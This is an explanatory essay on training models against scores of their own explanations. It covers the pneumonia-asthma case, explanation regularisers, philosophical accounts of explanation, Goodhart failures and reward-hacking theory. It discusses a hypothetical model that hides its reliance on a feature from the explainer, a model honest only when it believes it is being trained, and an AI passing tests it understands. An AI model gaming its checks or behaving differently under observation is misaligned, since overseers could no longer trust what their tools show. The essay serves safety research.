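# What makes an explanation good enough to be a training objective

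## Training a model on the quality of its explanations

Explanation-based training is a family of machine-learning methods that reward a model both for doing its task well and for having good explanations of how it does it. In ordinary training, a developer shows the model many examples, measures its errors and adjusts it until the errors are small, regardless of how it reaches the right answers. In explanation-based training, the developer also computes an explanation of the model's behaviour during training, scores it, and adjusts the model to improve that score too. Researchers call versions of this explanation regularisation, explanation-guided learning or, in AI safety research, interpretability-in-the-loop training.

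### The pneumonia model

The standard reason for wanting good explanations from a model comes from a healthcare project of the mid-1990s, which tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, which turn an input into a prediction through layers of arithmetic with many adjustable values, called parameters. The researchers chose logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, even though its AUC on one dataset was 0.77 and the networks reached 0.86. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing.)

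The researchers were deterred by a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. A less accurate system, which produced readable if-then rules, had learned it from the same data. The rule was true in the data because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would send asthmatics home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

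The researchers could not see the rule in the neural networks, but they inferred that the networks must have learned it too. That inference seems safe, because the logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and so did a fully readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to 9,847 of the old patient records two decades later. Testing on new patients would not have exposed the problem, since those patients had received the same care and the rule held for them too.

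The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem by dropping the asthma feature or retraining the networks without asthmatics. They gave up on the networks because they had no way of knowing what other problems remained. For example, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The later readable model did reveal two more suspicious patterns, for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain.

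Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, notes that an insurer forecasting deaths to set its prices should use the asthma pattern, because asthmatics who get the usual care do die less often. Whether the pattern is right depends on what it is used for, and that can't be determined from the data.

A version with two features is enough to follow most of the arguments about explanation-based training. Let x₁ be the severity of the pneumonia on arrival, from 0 to 1, and let x₂ be 1 for a patient with a history of asthma and 0 for anyone else. All the figures that follow are invented. Model A gives each patient the risk score

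score = −3 + 3x₁ − 2x₂

and converts the score to a probability of death with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A patient with the most severe pneumonia and no asthma scores 0, which is a 50% risk. Give the same patient asthma and the score drops to −2, a 12% risk. Model B uses −3 + 3.8x₁ − 0.2x₂ instead. Its figures for the same two patients are 69% and 65%, so it comes close to ignoring asthma.

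### The loss and its extra term

Training needs a single number to push down, and that number is the loss. For yes-or-no outcomes developers usually take the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, take minus its logarithm, and average over the examples. A patient who dies adds 0.11 to the sum if the model had put the risk at 90%, and 2.30 if it had put the risk at 10%. Gradient descent then does the pushing. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and moves all of them a short way in the direction that lowers it:

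θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the step size.

Developers often add a term to the loss, called a regulariser, that does not measure errors. A common one is the sum of the squared parameters, which favours models with small parameters. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes the effect as a bias, because the model that minimises the combined loss differs from the one that would have fitted the data best. Developers accept this bias when they have a reason to prefer the regularised model.

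An explanation-based regulariser is a term of this kind that rewards a model for having good explanations. It has two parts. The explainer takes the model, and usually an input, and returns an explanation. The explanation measure takes the explanation and returns a number meant to stand for its quality. With the number written so that lower is better, the general form is

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation penalty

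where the task loss measures errors on the task and λ (lambda), which is zero or more, sets how much the explanation counts. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the penalty as the average of S(E(C, x), e). E is the explainer, applied to a classifier C and an input x; e is the set of words that a human marked as the reason for the correct label; and S measures how far the two are apart. Keeping E and S separate helps, because either can be at fault while the other is fine.

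The penalty does not have to involve a human's reasons. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) splits it into two separately weighted terms, one for distance from a human-approved explanation and one for properties of the explanation itself. Researchers have proposed many versions of both. For example, a developer can penalise the slope of the output with respect to inputs that should not matter, or the size of the decision tree needed to imitate the network.

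Models A and B are simple enough that the explainer can read off the weights on x₁ and x₂ and report each one's share of the total. That gives 60% severity and 40% asthma for A, and 95% and 5% for B. An explanation that gives every input feature an importance score is called a feature attribution. The doctors do not want asthma to lower anyone's risk, so let the penalty be asthma's share. Suppose A has a task loss of 0.30 and B has a task loss of 0.35. B's loss is higher because asthma helps to predict who died.

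| Model | Task loss | Penalty | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.355 |

Model B has the lower total loss at λ = 0.5, and model A does at λ = 0.1. They tie at λ = 1/7, or about 0.14, where B's extra 0.05 of task loss equals λ times its 0.35 advantage in the penalty. The choice of λ therefore sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a better-scoring explanation.

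Gradient descent starts from one model and follows the slope of the total, rather than comparing two finished models in this way. In the example, the task loss pushes the asthma weight further below zero, the penalty pushes it back up, and the weight settles where the two balance. The penalty must have a slope that a computer can work out, and the explainer has to run repeatedly during training, so Ferreira and colleagues require the explainer to be differentiable and to use little time and memory. A doctor grading explanations by hand would be too slow, and the grades would not be differentiable.

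The formula doesn't specify λ, so developers have to choose it. Ross's 2018 master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, sets λ so that the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are similar in size. More often, developers try a range of values. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) tries nine, from 0.001 to 10, and keeps the one that gives the best classification on examples held back from training. This is a sensible way to get a good classifier, but it sets the weight on explanations by classification performance alone. A developer who cares about the reasons for their own sake might want a larger λ than this method would select.

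A model can be made easier to explain with little loss of accuracy. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) describes a penalty on interactions, which are cases where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Without interactions, a model is a sum of single-feature effects, and a reader can plot each one. At a penalty strength of λ = 0.1, the measured interaction fell from 0.855 to 0.073, while the error on test data rose only from 0.3703 to 0.3780, about 2%. On some small datasets, a well-chosen λ made the model more accurate because the interactions had been fitting noise. But in the asthma case the unwanted pattern is real, so removing it will reduce accuracy on any test data from the same hospitals.

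### Explaining a finished model and training an explainable one

Most work on explaining neural networks starts after training, when the parameters are fixed. A poor explainer then misleads the reader but doesn't change the model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) contrasts this approach with two ways of building transparency in earlier. A developer can choose a type of model that people can read by design. Caruana and colleagues did this with a model that keeps a separate graph for each feature, so an expert can delete or redraw the asthma graph. The developer can instead keep a flexible network and steer it during training with the explanation penalty.

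An explanation of a trained model has to match the model. When the explanation's score is used as a training objective, gradient descent instead changes the model to improve that score. It can do this by changing how the model makes decisions, as the developer intended, or by changing only the explainer's output.

A third model, C, could be a neural network that relies on asthma as heavily as A does, but in a part of its computation that the explainer does not read. Its task loss is 0.30, like A's, and its penalty is 0.05, like B's. At λ = 0.5 its total is 0.325, lower than either of theirs. C beats both at every λ above zero, so raising λ doesn't help. C is as dangerous as A, but its penalty is as low as B's because the explainer misses its reliance on asthma. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. It also happens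 in practice. Ferreira and colleagues trained text classifiers against an explainer that reads only a network's top layer. That explainer's explanations moved towards the human ones, but other explainers showed little or no change in which words the same classifiers relied on.

"Good explanation" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse during training, since an explanation can describe the model well or describe reasons that are good. "This model treats asthma as lowering the risk of death" is an excellent description of model A because it is true, short and useful to a doctor. The penalty still counts against it because doctors reject the reason it describes. This kind of penalty evaluates the model's reasons, which works only if the explanation reports them correctly. A penalty based only on the accuracy of the report would not penalize model A.

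### The alignment motive

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and it faces a harder form of the asthma problem. Good behaviour on the training data does not show which reasons produced it, and different reasons can lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. No behavioural score collected in training can separate that model from an honest one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano directs, therefore plans to explain a network's training behaviour in terms of its internal computation, use the explanations to predict what the network will do elsewhere, and build a better loss function from the predictions. Christiano puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. *It Is Reasonable To Research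 How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) makes a more modest case, that whether a model did something for the right reasons may be easier to specify from its internals than from its outputs. Nanda does not expect developers of the most capable models to train this way soon. The standard objection is that, as with model C, training against a detector of bad reasoning also rewards bad reasoning that the detector misses, and the developer may lose the one tool that could have shown something was wrong. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts this objection for the straightforward version of the method.

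### Two questions

In the asthma example, the penalty could target asthma's share of the explanation because the doctors already knew that feature was the problem. The same penalty would not have solved the problem with the neural networks of the 1990s, because the researchers were worried about patterns nobody had thought of, and penalising asthma's share does nothing about pregnancy or chest pain. To address that worry, a measure of explanation quality would have to detect bad reasons without a list of them, and keep detecting them while gradient descent searches for models like C.

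It is also unclear whether anyone can answer that before research on explanation has matured. Ross grants that quantifying an explanation's quality may seem difficult, but points to cases where it is straightforward, mostly where an expert can name the irrelevant inputs. Quintin, in *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup*, argues for practising now with crude explainers, because the better ones of the future will also have exploitable flaws. But the general problem still lacks a formal definition of explanation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that such a definition, with a procedure for checking explanations, would turn finding them into a search with an easily computed objective. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that nobody has yet turned the idea of a low loss "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

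## What philosophers count as a good explanation

A bird guide can describe a bird accurately without explaining why the bird looks the way it does. Since 1948, philosophers of science have tried to say what such a description lacks. They have proposed several accounts of explanation, and critics have found a counterexample or a serious difficulty for each. The accounts concern eclipses, tides and recoveries from illness rather than neural networks, but the counterexamples matter for training too. If a definition counts a bad explanation as good, a loss term built on that definition will reward the bad explanation.

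### Deriving the event from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. For example, when someone puts a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. Anyone who knows the laws of expansion and the facts about this thermometer can deduce the drop and the rise.

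Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). In this model, explanation and prediction are the same kind of argument and differ only in whether the event has already happened.

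The best-known counterexample is the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. One can deduce the length of the pole's shadow from the height of the pole, the position of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines. One can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, the position of the sun and the same law. Both deductions meet the four conditions, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

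Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* lists others. Given a law that storms follow falling barometer readings, a forecaster can deduce from a falling barometer that a storm is coming. But the barometer doesn't explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. In another example, John Jones takes his wife's birth-control pills. No man who takes the pills regularly becomes pregnant, so we can deduce that Jones won't, but the pills aren't the reason. Salmon concludes that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*). A regulariser that only checked whether a model's output followed from the explanation would accept the shadow, the barometer and the pills as explanations.

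### Finding what makes a difference

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, rejects the idea that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, is a good counterexample. It develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and in only about 25% of them. The right prediction for any one of these patients is therefore that paresis will not develop, but when it does, the untreated syphilis explains it.

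On Salmon's alternative, an explanation lists the factors that change the probability of the outcome. Within a group A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

A man's probability of pregnancy is zero whether or not he takes birth control pills, so the pills don't help explain why he isn't pregnant. A complete explanation divides the group into classes within which no further factor changes the probability, gives the probability for each class, and identifies the class the case belongs to.

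This handles irrelevance but not causation. If A causes B and B causes C, the three can have the same pattern of statistical relevance as when B causes both A and C. The asthma rule has the same problem, because asthma counts as relevant to the risk of death in records that leave out who went to intensive care, but those records don't show why.

Salmon later tried to explain events by tracing the physical processes that lead up to them. But these processes include details that don't explain the outcome. A billiard ball carries a chalk mark into a collision along with its momentum, and only the momentum explains where the balls go next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a gas expanding into a larger container. A record of every molecule's path wouldn't show that a vast number of other paths lead to the same final pressure. Similarly, a researcher can print every multiplication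 behind a neural network's output, but the printout, though complete and true, doesn't show which ones mattered.

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation shows how the outcome would change if someone intervened on its cause. An intervention changes one thing and affects the outcome only through that thing. Making a flagpole taller lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a second object doesn't change the pole. Similarly, pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm. Critics object that the account is circular as a definition of causation because "intervention" is itself a causal notion. Woodward accepts this and doesn't claim to reduce causation to something else. The objection matters less for neural networks, since researchers can set an internal value and run the network again. Work on causal abstraction depends on this ability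 because it compares a network with a simple causal model under such changes.

Interventions show which factors matter but not how much detail to keep. Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), proposes starting with a set of causal facts that guarantees the event, then removing details or making them less specific for as long as the facts still guarantee it. Whatever remains made a difference to the event. If a ball broke a window, the explanation leaves out the ball's colour and replaces its exact weight with "heavy enough". This can go too far, because "either a ball hit the window or an explosion shook it" is less specific and still guarantees the breakage, but explains it worse. Strevens therefore also requires the remaining facts to describe a single kind of causal process, a requirement that is much harder to state exactly than the rule for removing details.

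### Unification and why-questions

Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, judges a whole body of explanations at once. The best body derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument, with a preference for patterns that tightly limit what can fill them. On this view, the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height. Science already explains the sizes of things by how they came about and what has happened to them since. A second pattern that derived sizes from shadows would add no new conclusions, and using it instead of the first would lose many, because plenty of objects cast no useful shadow.

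The answer works less well for the planets. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones, with the same pattern and the same kind of premises. The two calculations are equally unified, but we normally think only the first explains anything. In *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, Roland discusses another worry, that someone too eager to unify will impose artificial structure on the world, and finds Kitcher's reply to it unsatisfactory.

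Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), argues that an explanation is an answer to a question, so it was a mistake to search for one relation between a theory and a fact. "Why is this conductor warped?" might mean why this one and not that one, or why now and not yesterday. Van Fraassen calls the alternatives the contrast class. The context also settles what kind of answer is relevant, such as a cause or a function. In van Fraassen's version of the flagpole story, someone chose a tower's height so that its shadow would have a certain length, and in that context the shadow seems to explain the height. The usual reply is that the builder's wish for the shadow explains the height, and the shadow itself doesn't.

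Kitcher and Salmon raised a more general objection in 1987. Van Fraassen puts no limit on what can count as relevant, so an astrologer could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules this out. But his theory then relies mostly on current science to separate good explanations from bad ones, and it gives little guidance where scientists disagree about what explains what, as researchers who study neural networks often do.

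### A formula for explanatory power

Schupbach and Sprenger (2010), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, set conditions that any measure of explanatory power should meet and prove that only one function meets them all. Let e be the fact to be explained, and h the explanation. Then

power = [P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)]

If h has a probability of 0.6 when e is true and 0.2 when e is false, the explanatory power is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The scale runs from −1, where h rules e out, through 0, where h doesn't change e's probability, to 1, where h guarantees e. People seem to judge explanations in roughly this way. In *Comparing Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, Schupbach (2010) tests several such measures against people's judgements and argues that one describes the judgements accurately.

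The formula assumes that h explains e and measures only how strong the explanation is. Suppose a barometer falls before 60% of storms and before 20% of calm days. Its fall then scores 0.5 as an explanation of the storm. The length of the shadow scores the maximum of 1 as an explanation of the pole's height, because it guarantees that height given the position of the sun.

Adding irrelevant material to h doesn't lower its score either. If h becomes "the barometer fell and this coin landed heads", both probabilities halve, to 0.3 and 0.1, and the power is still 0.5. The score also doesn't depend on how believable h is to begin with, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. This is fine for a measure of power alone, but it would be a serious fault in a training objective, which would need other terms to penalise padding, implausibility and explanations that reverse cause and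 effect.

### Explanatory virtues for neural networks

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies much of this philosophy to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour. It starts with two groups of researchers who studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and gave explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Researchers had no agreed way to choose between the two explanations.

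Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework first requires an explanation to be valid. It has to be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could fail. The framework then compares valid explanations on a longer list of "explanatory virtues", defined as properties that reliably indicate truth. Most of these have a formula. For example, accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the data it was fitted to, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to later data.

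Co-explanation, a relative of Kitcher's unification, is the extra credit for explaining several observations together. It is

log [ P(all the data | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ]

where E is the explanation. Suppose E says that asthma moves a model's risk score in the same direction for every patient, without saying which direction. For one patient, a fall in the score has probability 1/2. For two patients, two falls also have probability 1/2, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities gives 1/4. The ratio is 2, so E earns one bit of co-explanation (taking logarithms to base 2).

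Another virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, E is hard to vary if no small edit raises

log accuracy − complexity

An explanation that needs a new exception for each awkward case gains accuracy with every exception but pays for it in complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate four methods by how well each takes account of the virtues. Grouping a network's inputs into clusters makes testable claims but gives no causal chain. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, allow some features that hardly affect what the network does, so researchers can adjust those features freely without the explanation failing. Circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, give causal explanations, but researchers tend to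 study each one alone and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. Compact proofs do better. They turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure, and a higher figure and a shorter proof count as better. Nobody yet knows how to make these proofs informative for much larger models.

The ratings come from a rubric, not an experiment, so they show which virtues a method covers but not whether its explanations are true more often. Van Fraassen would also reject the premise that the virtues indicate truth. In his view, if a theory explains well, that is a reason to use it but no additional reason to believe it. A smaller problem is that a poor explanation can count as hard to vary if every small edit makes it worse, even though a completely different explanation would be much better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that their list may be incomplete,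 that the virtues overlap and can conflict, and that the right measure of simplicity is an open question.

### Choices left to the developer

A developer who wanted to turn any of these accounts into a loss term would have to make several choices that the philosophy leaves open, including which contrast to use. Model A from the pneumonia example gives a 12% risk to a patient with the most severe pneumonia and asthma. Asthma explains why the risk is 12% and not the 50% that the same patient would get without asthma, while severity explains why it is not the figure of under 1% for an asthmatic with the mildest pneumonia. Both explanations are correct, but an explainer that compares each asthmatic with another asthmatic will always give asthma a contribution of zero, so a penalty on that contribution would have no effect.

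An explanation can also be judged by how its readers understand it. *Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a good explanation should be objective, meaning that most members of a given audience understand it in the same way. This makes quality depend on the audience, which seems right, since a cardiologist and a patient need different things. The paper's formal definition is much weaker, because it counts an explanation as objective if it contains symbols or relationships, so a false sentence could qualify. The formal explanation function also takes only the model's predicted label as input, so, read literally, it would give two patients with the same label the same explanation even if the model had classified them for different reasons. The informal idea is better, but it would need a model of the audience, which the definition doesn't supply.

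Simplicity depends on the language of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish counting the things an explanation mentions, measuring its length, and finding the shortest program that generates it, and they note that these measures can rank explanations differently. Even a count depends on what is treated as one thing. Model A's score is −3 + 3x₁ − 2x₂, which uses two features. If we define "adjusted severity" as x₁ − ⅔x₂, the score becomes −3 + 3 × adjusted severity, which uses one. The model hasn't changed, and the new explanation is true and simpler by count, but it no longer mentions asthma. A developer who rewards simplicity therefore has to fix the vocabulary first, or the reward may favor explanations whose terms hide the most detail.

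Finally, the developer has to decide how much of one virtue to give up for another. Kitcher offers no general rule for weighing the number of patterns against the number of conclusions, and suggests that the better explanation will often be clear in particular cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend explanations on the Pareto frontier, where no alternative does better on one virtue without doing worse on another. This rules out some bad explanations but leaves many others. For example, an explanation of 20 words that predicts 90% of a model's outputs and one of 200 words that predicts 99% can both be on the frontier. To rank them, a loss function has to weigh the extra 180 words against the gain in accuracy. Researchers who study circuits want one that behaves like the whole network, leaves out nothing that matters and contains nothing unnecessary, but sometimes no circuit meets all three requirements.

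## What a measure needs before a model can be trained on it

Suppose a developer has made all these choices and has a measure that scores a model's explanations from 0 to 1. An obvious test is to have experts carefully judge some existing models' explanations and see whether the scores match their judgements. The invented figures below cover four ordinary models, which never trained on the score, and an optimised model, which the developer trained to score as high as possible.

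| Model | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary 3 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary 4 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Optimised | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The measure ranks the ordinary models correctly. The correlation between their scores and their quality is 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A line fitted to these models predicts a quality of 0.95 for a model that scores 1.0. The optimised model scores 1.0, but its explanations are worse than any other model's. With it included, the correlation across all five models is 0.03.

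The experts may have tested the measure correctly, but only on the kinds of model that ordinary training produces. Those tests can't show how it behaves on a kind that nobody has built yet. Training on the score will tend to produce such a model if gradient descent can reach it and it scores higher than the rest.

### Kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

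Regressional failure comes from noise. If

score = quality + noise

then picking the highest scores also picks models that were lucky with the noise. If quality and noise vary independently and by the same amount, a model that scores 0.4 above average will typically be only 0.2 above average in quality. Any inexact measure has this problem, but in this simple case a higher score still means a higher expected quality. Noise of this kind can't explain the optimised model in the table.

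In extremal failure, the relationship between score and quality changes at extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A measure that rewards short explanations could fail similarly. It might work well on explanations of 50 to 500 words, where shorter ones tend to be clearer, but give its best score to a three-word explanation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal failure harder to anticipate.

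Causal failure happens when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. Model C from the pneumonia example is another case, because it hides its reliance on asthma from the explainer.

Adversarial failure involves someone whose goals differ from those of the people using the measure. In a story from colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Gradient descent has no goals of its own, so adversarial failure doesn't describe ordinary training. It could apply to an AI system that understood how its developers were testing it and acted to pass the test.

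*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters here because regressional failure, which comes from noise alone, makes optimisation less useful, while the other kinds can make it harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make this distinction in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Under their weak law, over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and under their strong law it is harmful. They prove that which law holds depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

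*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a real example of a useless gain in score. One change to a system's instructions raised a judge's pass rate for the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### Proxies that cannot fail this way

It would be convenient to have a measure that stays safe however hard a developer optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is possible in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward for its actions. A policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward that the policy earns. The true reward and a proxy for it are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π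 and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. By this test, the score in the table is unhackable relative to the four ordinary models but hackable once the set includes the optimised model.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward to a clean attic than to a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone, but becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. One policy cleans the kitchen for certain and the attic half the time, for a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. Another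 cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, for 0.6 on both. The second policy scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

Their main theorem generalises this. If the set contains some policy together with all small variations on it, an unhackable proxy must either rate every policy the same or rank them exactly as the true reward does. So a useful but imperfect proxy is hackable on any such set. Keeping only near-optimal policies doesn't help, since those also have small variations. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies.

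The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Explanation measures don't have this structure, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the theorem again using slopes, and half of that argument does apply to explanation measures. At any setting of a network's parameters where both the score and the true quality have a slope, some small change to the parameters raises the score and lowers the quality, unless the two slopes point in exactly the same direction. A network can have billions of parameters, so an imperfect measure's slope is very unlikely to match that of the true quality everywhere.

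The other half is that two functions whose slopes always agree must rank everything identically. This relies on a property of expected reward that explanation measures may lack. For example, a measure that equals the true quality up to 0.5 and stays constant above that never reverses a ranking, but it gives the same score to every explanation above 0.5. A developer who could build such a measure would already know how to measure quality, though. And if what counts as a good explanation depends on the question, there may be no single true quality whose slope the measure could match.

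The definition is also very strict, counting even tiny reversals and reversals between models that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One looser version counts a reversal only if the two models differ by more than some tolerance in both proxy score and true quality. Ordinary 4 and the optimised model differ by 0.2 in score and 0.7 in quality, so they would still count at a tolerance of 0.1. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes another version. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward on some reference policy, and hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy reward has a lower true reward than the reference. If the ordinary models, whose average quality is 0.51, serve as the reference, the optimised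 model is a clear case of hacking.

### Five conditions

Developers probably cannot find a measure that is safe under unlimited optimisation, so they have to ask whether a measure will stay reliable for a particular kind of model and training method. The failures above suggest five conditions.

- Among the models that training can reach, a low penalty implies a good explanation.
- Good models can reach a low penalty.
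- The developer can compute the measure and optimise it at a reasonable cost.
- The model can't lower the penalty by changing only what the explainer sees.
- A held-out check exists, meaning a test of explanation quality that played no part in training.

A low penalty can show that an explanation is good only given some account of what "good" means. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a network has no single correct explanation, but has a best one once the researcher has chosen what to ask about the network, which explanations to allow and how to measure their errors. It also warns that a researcher can make these choices so that a favoured explanation comes out best.

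To label a network's features automatically, developers have a language model write descriptions of each feature and keep the one that best lets another language model predict when the feature is active. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that this score doesn't measure whether the same description fits other features. "Names of cities" could score well for twenty features without telling a reader how they differ. The collision rate was 82.1% even in a set of descriptions written by human experts. The paper expects automatic labels to do no better but leaves that test to later work.

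A simpler test is to apply the measure to interpretations of an untrained network. *Position* (2026) notes that some popular methods give plausible interpretations of networks whose parameters are still random. These networks haven't learned anything, so a measure that gives such interpretations a low penalty isn't measuring how well they describe what a network has learned.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies a method that has trouble meeting the next three conditions. The method trains two networks together. A selector picks the features that matter for each input, and a predictor uses only those features. The loss is the prediction error plus a penalty of λ for each feature picked. In the paper's example, the task is to predict a café's profit, which depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea at 20°C or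 above. Temperature matters every day because it determines which rule applies, so the right explanation has three features on cold days and four on warm ones.

L2X, an earlier version of the method, must select the same number of features for every input. Three features are too few to explain a warm day correctly, but selecting four means including an irrelevant one on a cold day, so no amount of training can make L2X explain both correctly. Even when the number can vary, if λ is large enough, dropping a relevant feature improves the objective despite the extra error.

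Picking a feature is also an all-or-nothing choice, so the loss has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Another earlier version, INVASE, gets round this with reinforcement learning, which makes it slow to train. Ellinson and colleagues instead let the selector keep a fraction m of each feature's value x and fill the rest with a replacement value r:

input to predictor = m·x + (1 − m)·r

A small change in m now makes a small change in the loss. A heavy penalty from the start could still make training settle on a poor solution, so they raise λ with the square of the time elapsed, which puts it at a quarter of its final value halfway through. Their explanation also consists of fractions, so anyone who wants a list of features has to choose a cut-off.

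The café example also shows how a model can lower the penalty without changing what it relies on. Earlier versions usually replace an unpicked feature with zero. The selector can then leave out temperature only on warm days, and the predictor can learn that a zero for temperature means "warm". The predictions stay just as accurate, but the explanation for every warm day omits temperature. If 60% of days are warm, the correct explanations average 3.6 features and the ones that leak temperature this way average 3. Leaking therefore lowers the loss by 0.6λ, and raising λ increases that reduction.

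Ellinson and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the outcome depends on which range a feature falls in rather than on its exact value. Some leaking pair of networks then has a lower loss than the intended pair, even when λ is small enough for the intended pair to keep every important feature. In the café example, one such pair wrongly leaves out temperature on 60% of days. Training may not find such a pair, but the error rates in their experiments were often close to what the proof allows.

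They fix this by replacing a feature with a random draw from its usual values, so that a missing temperature looks like any other temperature. On six artificial datasets with known answers, the repaired method found 97% to 100% of the important features, and at most 4% of the features it picked were wrong. They draw each feature separately, which can produce odd combinations, such as a freezing day with record iced tea sales. A predictor could in principle learn to spot these combinations, but they found no leakage in their tests, including those with strongly correlated features.

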